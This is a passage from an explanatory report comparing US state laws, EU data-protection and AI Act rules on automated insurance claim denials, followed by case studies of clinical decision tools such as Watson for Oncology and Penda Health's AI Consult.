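Insurers must also check the tool's accuracy periodically, describe its use in their written policies and let regulators inspect it. When they refuse a request in writing, they must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision. Reviewers who sign large numbers of denials might therefore receive many calls. One medical director at Cigna signed 60,000 in a month.

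### How the later laws differ

Four states followed in 2025 with the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025), the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) and the Texas Legislature's SB 815. More states passed laws in 2026. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) summarises those of Georgia, Iowa, Utah and Washington, and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) adds Colorado's. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan's *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) covers Alabama and Indiana.

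The Maryland entries below follow the text that the state's House passed. A dash means that the text or summary contains no such rule.

| State | Who must decide | Record | Disclosure and reporting | Audit | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Licensed physician or competent professional | Reviewer must consider doctor's recommendation, history and circumstances | Written policies, available on request | Regulators may inspect; insurer checks periodically | January 2025 |
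| Maryland | Health care provider; software may not deny | Software must use patient's clinical information | Quarterly report on denials that used software | Regulator may inspect; insurer checks quarterly | October 2025 |
| Texas | Not software, "wholly or partly" | – | Denial notice gives clinical basis and criteria | Regulator, at any time | Plans issued or renewed from January 2026 |
| Nebraska | Physician or, in some cases, clinical peer | – | To regulator, doctors, members and public | Regulator, at any time | Signed June 2025 |
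| Washington | Licensed physician or professional | Reviewer must consider doctor's recommendation, history and circumstances | Reviewer's credentials; yearly share of denials aided by AI | Regulator; periodic review | June 2026 |
| Arizona | Medical director, using independent judgment | – | – | – | After June 30, 2026 |
| Iowa | Qualified reviewer or clinical peer | – | Reviewer's qualifications, to the doctor | – | July 2026 |
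| Indiana | Health professional, before AI lowers a billing code | Reviewer must read medical record | – | – | July 2026 |
| Alabama | Not AI alone | Insurer must use history, circumstances and record | Yearly certificate to regulator | Periodic accuracy checks | October 2026 |
| Colorado | Qualified professional must review | Software must use individual history | – | Periodic accuracy checks | January 2027 |
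| Georgia | Human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | – | – | – | January 2027 |
| Utah | Person using independent medical judgment | – | To regulator, doctors and members; public statistics | – | January 2027 |

A clinical peer is a health professional in the same field as the professional who requested the care, or a similar one. Only California, Washington and Indiana specify what the human reviewer must look at. Alabama, Colorado and Maryland regulate the information used in the automated part of the decision. Those rules would not have stopped the pneumonia model.

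Indiana's law concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one on the bill, for example by treating a long consultation as a short one. Because the insurer still pays something, a law about denials may not cover it. Illinois has also passed a law on downcoding, which takes effect in 2028. It lets software flag a bill, but a person must make or review every decision to lower the code.

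Differences in definition could matter just as much. Nebraska's AI rule covers only "artificial intelligence-based" algorithms, so it might not apply to PxDx, which compares codes against a fixed list. Nebraska separately requires a physician to decide refusals, but only for prior authorization, and PxDx is used after treatment. Texas defines an algorithm as any computerized series of steps, and its law includes care already received, so it is much more likely to cover PxDx.

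Nebraska's law restricts financial incentives more than the other states' laws do. A company that reviews requests may not be paid according to how many it denies, and it may not reward or punish its reviewers on that basis. If the law applied to traditional Medicare, paying the WISeR companies for each refusal would probably be illegal in Nebraska.

Maryland bans software from denying care and also makes insurers report whether they used software "in making" each denial. The two rules are consistent only if software may help a person deny care. Washington's yearly figure for the share of denials aided by AI will be hard to interpret, because an insurer that runs every request through the same program would report 100%, however fair its decisions were. A more useful measure would compare how often appeals succeed when software did and didn't recommend the denial.

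### A denial signed after ten seconds

Suppose a program recommends denying a back scan because it found no record of six weeks of physiotherapy. The record is in the patient's file, in a scanned letter. A licensed physician sees the recommendation with a one-line reason, clicks "agree" after ten seconds and never opens the file.

In Nebraska, an AI-based algorithm may not be "the sole basis" of a denial, and Iowa's law uses the same test. If a physician approved a denial that the software recommended, the insurer would argue that the approval was a second basis. The patient would answer that the approval was the decision itself, and that its only basis was the software's recommendation. The patient has the better argument, because a basis is a reason for a decision.

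But the insurer could satisfy the "sole basis" wording with little extra effort. If the physician had also glanced at the patient's age and diagnosis, the software would no longer have been the sole basis for the denial, and the letter on page 11 would still be unread. The wording rules out denials made without human involvement, but it offers little protection against a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software.

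Nebraska patients have a second argument, because state law requires a physician to make the denial. In the Cigna case, Judge Drozd rejected the idea that a medical director decides a claim merely by pushing a button. He was interpreting a health plan, though, and a court might read a statute differently.

Georgia's wording looks even weaker. AI may not issue a denial until a human reviewer has carried out a review in which a clinical peer "participates", and it may not supersede that peer's judgment. If the physician in the example counts as a peer, she participated, and because she agreed with the software, it did not supersede her judgment. The denial would probably be lawful unless regulators or courts require more than a click to count as participation.

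Texas law is less clear. An insurer's reviewers may not use an automated system "to make, wholly or partly," a denial on medical grounds. A physician who only clicks to confirm the software's denial has arguably left at least part of the decision to the software. But an earlier draft, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025) as it left a Senate committee, would also have banned software that suggests, recommends or helps with a denial. Legislators removed those words, and an insurer can cite the removal as evidence that recommendations are allowed. The Kansas Legislative Research Department describes the Texas law as permitting AI only for administrative support and fraud detection, but the statute just exempts those two uses from the ban and doesn't mention approvals.

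Of these state laws, Arizona's most clearly bars a medical director from signing a denial after ten seconds of review. The director must review each denial individually, "exercise independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". Utah has adopted nearly the same test. Because the test covers any source, it also applies to a physician who signs whatever a nurse recommends.

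However, it is difficult to prove that a physician did not use independent judgment. The physician could say that she has reviewed thousands of back scans and that ten seconds was enough. Sometimes that would be true, since a competent doctor might properly refuse a request in that time if it described only three days of mild back pain. A regulator would have to look at many of her decisions to see, for example, how often she disagreed with the software and whether she took longer over complicated files.

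The duty to read in California and Washington is easier to check. The physician in the example broke it because she did not consider the patient's history, and the computer's log would show that she never opened the file. Neither rule settles whether she may read a summary written by a language model instead. She could study the summary for five minutes and make the same mistake if it left out the physiotherapy letter. To prevent this, a legislature would do best to combine the two approaches, requiring the reviewer to read the relevant records and reach her own conclusion. It could also make insurers log which documents she opened.

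### Health decisions outside these laws

Automatic approvals remain legal, and Iowa's law expressly allows an algorithm to do the first review of a request. This is the least worrying gap, since patients seldom object to a fast approval. But none of the laws in the table limits how many requests an insurer may send to reviewers.

Administrative denials are a bigger gap. KFF notes that almost all the state laws apply to decisions about medical necessity and may not cover a refusal made because the plan excludes a service. In the back scan example, the insurer might reject the request as incomplete because a box about physiotherapy was empty. The patient would still go without the scan, but no physician would have to look at the request. Some of this freedom is justified because nobody needs medical training to see that a policy has expired. Regulators would need to watch whether administrative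 refusals rise after a state restricts medical ones.

The largest gap is in employer insurance. ERISA generally exempts self-funded plans, in which a private employer pays the medical bills itself, from state insurance law, and KFF expects it to displace state AI rules on claims as well. Most workers with employer insurance are in self-funded plans, though their insurance cards may not show it. Two Californians with the same insurer's card could have the same scan refused by the same software and physician but have different legal protections. The one whose plan is funded by the insurer can rely on California's rules, while the one in a self-funded plan has to rely on ERISA's own duties of fair review and prudence, which the Cigna plaintiffs are also using.

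Federal rules also govern most Medicare Advantage decisions, so these state laws largely don't apply to nH Predict, although California's restriction on group data would closely fit it.

Both federal and state rules apply to Medicaid. Under federal rules for privately managed Medicaid plans, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny a service. In ordinary legal language an individual is a human being, so software can't issue the denial. But the rule doesn't mention AI, and as in Nebraska, it is unclear whether a ten-second signature is enough. States can set stricter terms in their contracts with the plans, such as requiring them to disclose their use of AI. California's SB 1120 covers the state's Medicaid plans only to the extent that the state obtains any federal approval it needs and doesn't endanger its federal funding.

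### Home and motor claims

Home and motor insurers decide whether the policy covers the event, whether the customer's account is true and what the repair should cost. They don't have to judge medical necessity, so the health laws don't apply.

Lemonade, a US insurer that sells home, renters', car and pet policies, automates claim payments more than most insurers. A customer reports a loss, such as a stolen bicycle, to a chatbot in the company's app. Software then checks the claim against the policy and looks for signs of fraud. It can pay a simple claim within seconds, and it passes the rest to staff for review. In 2021 Lemonade said that it does not let AI reject claims, which is similar to what health insurers say about prior authorization.

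A wrong automatic payment costs the insurer money, and the customer has no reason to object. A low automatic estimate is a bigger problem. If software values a $1,400 car repair at $800, the customer is $600 short even though nobody denied the claim. Downcoding in health insurance is similar, and a law that covers only outright denials would apply to neither.

Florida's HB 527 would have required a human decision for every claim denial, but it failed. The rule would have caught cases in which software misread a policy or confused two customers. It would also have required a person to decide denials that need no judgment, such as a claim for a car that the policy never covered. A cheaper alternative would be to require a human decision only when the customer disputes the denial, but this would do little for customers who give up without disputing it.

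Home and motor insurers still have to obey general laws on unfair claims practices where no specific statute applies. In 2023 the NAIC, the state regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin on AI covering all state-regulated insurance, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by early April 2026. Under the bulletin, decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the bans on unfair trade practices and illegal discrimination. Insurers should have written policies on AI use, along with controls to limit harm. Regulators may ask how an insurer or its vendor developed, tested and audited a system.

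The bulletin does not require a human to make denials. It is useful mainly because regulators can use it to demand evidence about software used in any kind of claim, including a motor estimate that is $600 too low. How much it helps will depend on whether regulators ask for that evidence and have staff who can judge it.

### Enforcing a promise or a statute

In 2025, the industry voluntarily pledged to have medical professionals review clinical denials. ERISA doesn't stop insurers from honoring it, so the pledge could help members of self-funded plans, whom state laws can't protect. But like the weaker statutes, the pledge doesn't specify how carefully the professional must review a denial. Members would be in a stronger position if insurers wrote the pledge into plan documents. The Lokken case has been able to continue because UnitedHealthcare's plan documents contain a similar promise.

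The state laws have more force on paper. California's managed care regulator can impose a penalty for each failure to comply and must check compliance during its periodic inspections of health plans. A health plan that wilfully violates the law commits a crime. A 2026 Maryland law lets the insurance commissioner investigate a company whose denials rise significantly, especially for emergency care, according to Silverboard and colleagues. This trigger is sensible, but it will miss an insurer whose denial rate has been too high for years.

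Alabama's penalties look small. The version of the bill that passed the state Senate capped fines at $5,000, according to Farish (2026) in *Fiscal Note*. The total could still be serious if the cap applied to each wrongful denial. But if it covered an entire practice of wrongful denials, the fine would be far less than the $2.4 million a year that Cigna expected to save by adding one nerve test to PxDx.

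ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that Arizona recently stopped requiring the responsible medical director to sign each prior authorization denial. Insurers must still keep internal records of who was responsible, and the regulator may take action if they don't. Little is lost by dropping the signature, because a signature doesn't show independent judgment, as the denials signed by Cigna's doctors illustrate. A recorded name doesn't show it either, so an investigator would also need to know what the director read.

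Lawsuits have challenged bulk denials more directly. Neither the Cigna case nor the UMR settlement depended on a law about AI. This suggests that patients and regulators can challenge automated denials under ordinary rules if they can find out how the insurer made them.

### The insurers' objections

Insurers' main objection to SB 1120 in 2024 was to a requirement in an earlier draft that the reviewer come from the same or a similar specialty as the treating doctor. Three trade groups, including America's Health Insurance Plans, jointly argued that this would add cost and that patients could already take a dispute to independent medical review. They also wrote that insurers had used automated tools for years, never in isolation, and that health professionals monitored the tools.

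The specialty requirement would have been expensive, since an insurer may have few paediatric heart surgeons available to review requests. The final law requires only that the reviewer be a professional competent in the clinical issues, which largely addresses that objection. The argument about independent review is weaker because so few patients appeal.

A duty to read the file would still cost insurers money. If an insurer denies 10,000 requests a year, its physicians would spend about 28 hours on them at ten seconds each. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,670 hours, or most of one physician's working year. At $200 an hour for the physician's time, each ten-minute review would cost about $33.

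A doctor's review is cheap protection for a patient who needs a $1,000 scan, but it would cost more than a $30 blood test. The insurer would probably pay for the blood test or send the bill back for a corrected code. Some unnecessary tests would get through and premiums might rise a little, but the insurer wouldn't tell a patient that a doctor had found her test unnecessary when no doctor had considered it. Arizona's budget staff said they could not estimate the effect of the state's law in advance, according to a summary from the Arizona Legislature.

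These laws could also delay decisions. Software can still approve clear cases at once, but if physicians spend longer on each denial and the insurer hires no one else, every other request in their queue waits longer, including those they will approve. Deadlines can counter this. California allows five business days for most decisions and 72 hours when the patient faces a serious threat. Nebraska goes further by treating a request as approved if the reviewer misses the deadline of seven days, or 72 hours for urgent care. Those limits start when the reviewer has all the necessary information, so an insurer can still gain time by asking for another document.

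Not every insurer has opposed these laws. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act signed into law* describes the state's act as a consensus the company helped reach with hospitals and doctors. The company accepted the physician requirement, the deadlines and the ban on using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Its acceptance weakens the claim that such rules are unworkable, although the AI ban is the easiest of them to satisfy.

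### The federal attempt to displace state AI laws

The Trump administration argues that a patchwork of state AI laws could make the United States less competitive. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget law. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended withholding AI-related federal money from states with "burdensome" rules. In December an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to KFF.

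The order doesn't repeal any state statute. To remove one, the task force would have to win in court, or Congress would have to pass a law. In 2026 the administration asked Congress, in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. The framework would preserve general state laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud, and it contains nothing specific to health insurance.

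SB 1120 could fall on either side of that line, because it regulates AI by name but also protects consumers in a field that states have long regulated. KFF considers the question open. In late May 2026, Silverboard and colleagues wrote that Congress had not yet passed significant legislation on AI in health care.

Arizona's law may be the safest from a federal law against state AI rules, which would have to be very broad to cover it, because it never mentions AI. An earlier draft in the Arizona Legislature would have banned using AI to deny claims, but the final version requires a medical director to exercise independent judgment, whatever the source of the recommendation. California's older requirement that a qualified professional decide would probably survive for the same reason, even if the rest of SB 1120 did not.

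A single national standard would be easier for patients to understand, and insurers would no longer have to track a dozen definitions and reporting forms. KFF warns that it could mean lax oversight under the current administration. The states' requirements for the decision itself are similar enough that an insurer would satisfy nearly all of them if its physicians read the file, reached their own conclusions and recorded their reasons. The better argument for a federal law is that Congress could extend the same protection to workers in self-funded plans, which no state can do.

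## European Union law: the right to human intervention in automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes without a person. It has applied in all member states since 2018 and covers banks, employers and public bodies as well as insurers. But it is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and that word raises much the same problem as "sole basis" does in Nebraska and Iowa.

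### When software decides alone

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them to a similar degree. Refusing an insurance claim should meet the last condition, because the customer loses money they believe they are owed under the contract. The software doesn't have to be AI. A fixed check of billing codes, like Cigna's PxDx, is automated processing, and so is a prediction from nH Predict.

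The GDPR doesn't define "solely". *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated if it happens "without human intervention". Under joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities in 2018, an insurer can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click a button, although a literal reading of that phrase would allow this. The authorities expect the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they don't count someone who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it. The guidelines carry weight with regulators but do not bind courts.

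The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the rules on automated decisions. Under the new text, *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. That wording makes it hard to count merely clicking "approve" as a review, but courts will still have to decide how much more a reviewer must do.

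Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if the customer never objects. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The exceptions and the rule for health data

Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide at least the same rights, according to the Court.

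Even when one of the exceptions applies, an automated decision may be based on health data only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The table compares a home insurance claim with a health claim.

| Insurer's justification | Claim for a burst pipe | Claim for a back scan |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for the contract | Enough, if automation really is necessary | Not enough without explicit consent or a public-interest law |
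| Authorised by law | Enough, if the law contains safeguards | Enough only if the law also meets the public-interest test or the patient explicitly consents |
| Explicit consent | Enough | Enough, if it also covers the health data |

Insurers can't be sure that the contract exception applies even to the burst pipe claim. They can argue that customers expect quick payment and that staff could not handle thousands of small claims in time. A customer can reply that employees settled claims long before software did, so automation is convenient but not necessary. Consent is also an uncertain basis, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely. Someone who needs money for an operation is hardly free to refuse unless the insurer also offers a decision by a person.

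Article 22 also does not distinguish between approvals and refusals. The American state laws do not restrict automatic approvals, but in the EU an instant approval of a back scan is arguably an automated decision based on health data, which the insurer needs to justify. Few patients would complain about being approved, so applying the rule to approvals burdens insurers for little benefit.

Section 37 of Germany's federal data protection act allows software alone to decide an insurance claim if the decision grants what the customer asked for. Software may also refuse all or part of a claim by applying a binding fee schedule for medical treatment, provided the customer can get a person to intervene and can contest the result. This division is sensible because applying a fee schedule takes much less judgement than deciding whether a patient needs a scan.

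The right to human intervention has the same main weakness as American appeals, in that it helps only people who use it. The insurer must tell customers that it makes automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", but many people never read such notices. For customers who do ask for human intervention, the 2018 guidelines set a fairly high standard. The reviewer should assess all the relevant data, including anything new the customer sends.

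### How a credit score became a decision

SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A woman called OQ in the judgment failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to let her see her data and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

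The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse turned down her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court answered that it could, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low. The score therefore affected the consumer significantly, and the Court treated it as the decision even though the bank formally refused the loan.

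The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made the decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

A commentary on the ruling published by Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, notes that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, and that it was not obvious that a score is a decision. The Court gave no percentage above which reliance on a score becomes strong. It did not ban credit scores, but sent the case back to Wiesbaden for a decision on whether German law validly authorises them, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

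In a February 2025 ruling involving another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If the company says this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

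### A claims handler who nearly always agrees

SCHUFA concerned loans, and the Court has not held that its reasoning extends to insurance claims. Suppose an insurer's software recommends refusing 1,000 health claims in a year, and the claims handlers refuse 970 of them. This resembles SCHUFA, where banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. A patient could argue that the recommendation plays the determining role and is therefore the decision. If so, the insurer would need explicit consent or a suitable law, because the software used health data.

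If its handlers actually read the files, the insurer can fairly reply that a 97% agreement rate doesn't prove they relied on the software, since good software and careful people should agree most of the time. The insurer could test this by giving handlers a random sample of the same files without the recommendation. If they still refuse about 97%, the recommendation has little effect. If they refuse only 60%, the recommendation is probably responsible for more than a third of the refusals, and the insurer would find it difficult to deny that its handlers draw strongly on it.

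Patients can't run that test, and they rarely know how long a handler spent on their file. But the GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply with its basic principles, so a regulator could ask the insurer for its agreement rates and its logs of each review.

SCHUFA fits best when one company produces the recommendation and another acts on it. An insurer that runs its own software has both the score and the reasons for it, so the gap in protection that worried the Court is smaller. The patient may then do better to argue that the handler's approval isn't real human involvement, as the 2018 guidelines suggest. On either argument, "draws strongly" is a stricter test for the insurer than "sole basis", because glancing at one other fact in the file would not change how much weight the handler gave the recommendation.

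An insurer that wants to stay outside Article 22 has a reason to make its human reviews thorough. Alternatively, it could automate decisions openly, ask for explicit consent and offer human review to anyone who objects. Many customers might prefer this option for small dental bills.

### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also settle the argument about necessity in the companies' favour. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) states that the fact that a human could also take a decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". The controller is the organisation that decides why and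 how to use the data, in this case the insurer.

The Commission's proposal would take away the best argument of a customer claiming for a burst pipe, which is that the contract does not require automation. Health claims would change less, because the proposal left the separate rule on health data in place. The Commission aimed for legal certainty, and insurers that already pay simple claims within seconds would gain some. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would move away from a prohibition on automated decisions with limited exceptions.

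Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council, seem to have shared some of that concern. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi reported that the Council's early draft appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Until the two agree on a final text, Article 22 applies as it stands.

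### What the AI Act covers

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use and places the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. These include risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, as Funds Europe notes. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, doesn't mention the handling of private insurance claims.

| Use of AI | Status under the AI Act | High-risk duties start |
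|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance | High-risk | December 2, 2027 |
| Eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, when used by or for a public authority | High-risk | December 2, 2027 |
| Medical devices that an outside body must assess | High-risk | August 2, 2028 |
| Private insurance claims | Not listed | None |

As a result, the Act regulates the program that sets the price of a woman's private health policy more strictly than the program that recommends refusing her operation, even though the refusal could easily harm her more. One defence of this choice is that a policyholder can enforce her contract in court, while an applicant quoted a high price has little to enforce. But a sick policyholder may not have time for a lawsuit.

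Many Europeans get their healthcare through public systems or statutory insurance funds. If such a fund acts as or for a public authority, software it uses to decide who is eligible for treatment may well fall under the public benefits entry. Two patients who are refused the same operation could then have different protection because one is publicly insured and the other privately.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the provider to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

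- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is failing;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who could face discipline for overruling the software too often would arguably lack the authority. Article 14 is more specific about oversight than Article 22, and it usefully names automation bias. But reviewers who know about the bias may still miss the software's mistakes, and experiments can test whether they do. The Act also doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a case.

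The EU originally planned to apply these duties from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a draft containing the later dates in the table and attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities. The EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on June 29, 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it came into force in July.

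### The insurance authority's opinion

Private claims software still has to comply with insurance law. In August 2025 the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA, 2025) published an opinion on how national supervisors should apply that law to AI. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025), the opinion covers systems outside the AI Act's prohibited and high-risk categories, so it applies to claims handling.

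The opinion interprets existing rules, including Solvency II, the EU's main law on how insurers manage their risks and finances. It creates no new ones, as DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) points out. EIOPA expects an insurer to match its controls to the harm a system could do. Its guidance covers data quality, record-keeping, explanations for customers and human oversight. An insurer might therefore need only light checks on software that sorts incoming post, but much closer supervision of software that recommends refusing cancer treatment.

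Like the American regulators' model bulletin, the opinion is most useful to a supervisor questioning an insurer. The Central Bank of Ireland, for example, could ask an insurer what happens to claims handlers who reject the software's advice. A customer can't sue an insurer for ignoring the opinion and would have to rely on her contract or Article 22, or persuade the supervisor to investigate.

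## Treatment suggestions to clinicians: Watson for Oncology and AI Consult

The EU's AI Act calls for the people who oversee high-risk software to be able to override it. Doctors have usually been able to, because most software that suggests treatments leaves the decision to them. Two such systems are Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to cancer hospitals in the 2010s, and AI Consult, which clinics in Nairobi use today. Watson became known for bad advice. AI Consult reduced errors in a large study, but a later trial did not show that patients did better.

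Watson ranked treatments for a doctor to choose from, while AI Consult checks a decision the clinician has already written down.

### How Watson ranked cancer treatments

A doctor entered details of a case into Watson, such as the type and stage of the tumour and the patient's age and earlier treatments. The program sorted the possible treatments into three groups (recommended, for consideration and not recommended) and linked them to supporting research. The doctor then chose a treatment from the list or ignored it.

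To learn such a ranking, a program needs example patients and a "right" treatment for each. Watson's examples came from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, IBM engineers and the hospital were blamed in IBM's internal documents for training Watson on a few hypothetical cases and a few specialists' recommendations instead of real patient data and guidelines. The hospital said it had started with real patient data and that IBM decided to switch to hypothetical cases.

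Invented cases raise no privacy problems and let trainers include combinations of illnesses that a hospital seldom sees. But they have no real outcomes, so the program could learn only what a specialist would prescribe, not whether the treatment worked. Other hospitals may therefore have been buying the preferences of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, as Gizmodo pointed out. Those preferences were probably good for patients in New York, but they could be poor advice for a hospital that can't get the same drugs or whose patients can't afford them.

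### Why agreement with doctors is not benefit

Most published tests of Watson measured how often it agreed with doctors. In one of the best known, reported in 2018, doctors at Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India, compared Watson's advice on 638 breast cancers with their own tumour board's decisions and found 93% agreement.

The method made a high agreement rate more likely. The researchers counted a case as agreement if Watson had put the board's choice in either of its top two groups. Where the two disagreed, the board reviewed the case again without seeing Watson's answer, because some treatments had become available since its first decision. That reason was fair, but the board did not review the cases where it already agreed with Watson, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate.

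Even perfect agreement with a tumour board would show little about whether Watson helped patients. If Watson agrees with the board on 93 of 100 patients, those 93 get the same treatment with or without it. Any benefit or harm has to come from the other seven, and an agreement study doesn't show whether Watson or the board was right about them. A program that always agreed with the board would never change a treatment there, though it might still be useful in a small hospital with no tumour board. To show that, researchers would have to compare outcomes for patients treated with and without the program.

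### The unsafe recommendations

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented in June and July 2017. The slides, as quoted by Healthcare Dive, described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In the example that most news reports repeated, Watson suggested chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that can cause fatal bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding.

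That man was hypothetical. According to Advisory Board (2018), a health care research firm, Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the unsafe advice came from IBM's testing of the system and never reached real patients. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, also wrote that no patients were harmed. IBM said it had improved the system over the previous year, including by adding national guidelines for several cancers.

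The hospital had a point, since tests exist to find such mistakes, but some of the complaints in the slides came from customers using the product. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that his hospital had bought Watson for marketing and "can't use it for most cases". A specialist who ignores bad advice keeps the patient safe, but the hospital gets no benefit from the software it paid for. A doctor with little experience of cancer would have had more to gain from Watson, but would also have been less likely to notice that bevacizumab was dangerous for a bleeding patient.

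In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The products named in the announcement did not include Watson for Oncology.

### AI Consult's three signals

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship and treats conditions ranging from infants' fevers to high blood pressure. Penda first tried rule-based decision trees for some common conditions. Together with other efforts, these raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but they covered few of the problems that patients brought in. In February 2024, Penda introduced an early version of AI Consult, which used a language model. Clinicians had to press a button to get its advice and did so in only about 60% of visits.

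The current version runs automatically whenever the clinician fills in a key field of the patient's record (the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moves on. It sends what they have written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Penda originally planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

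The table shows the three signals. The last column comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), in which independent physicians judged the records afterwards. That column includes visits in which the software ran unseen for comparison.

| Signal | What appears | What the clinician must do | Visits ending on this signal for treatment that had a treatment error |
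|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A checkmark | Nothing | 34% |
| Yellow | A ringing bell | Nothing; may open the advice | 54% |
| Red | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing | 68% |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician may leave the decision as it is. If they change it, the software checks again. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, was about to send a four-month-old boy home with a cold when a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She then listened to his chest and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

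Errors were twice as common after a red signal as after a green one, so the colours are clearly informative. But the physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the green visits. A clinician who took the checkmark as proof that the treatment was right would often be mistaken, at least by those physicians' standards.

Penda also had to decide how serious a problem must be to trigger a pop-up. In early tests, the software often showed red because the clinician had not recorded every part of the patient's history. Asking for a fuller history was reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their whole way of taking notes to provide it, and people who see too many alerts stop reading them. Penda relaxed that rule, but the software still showed red when vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, were missing.

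### The 2025 study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in the background and showed them nothing. The published total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

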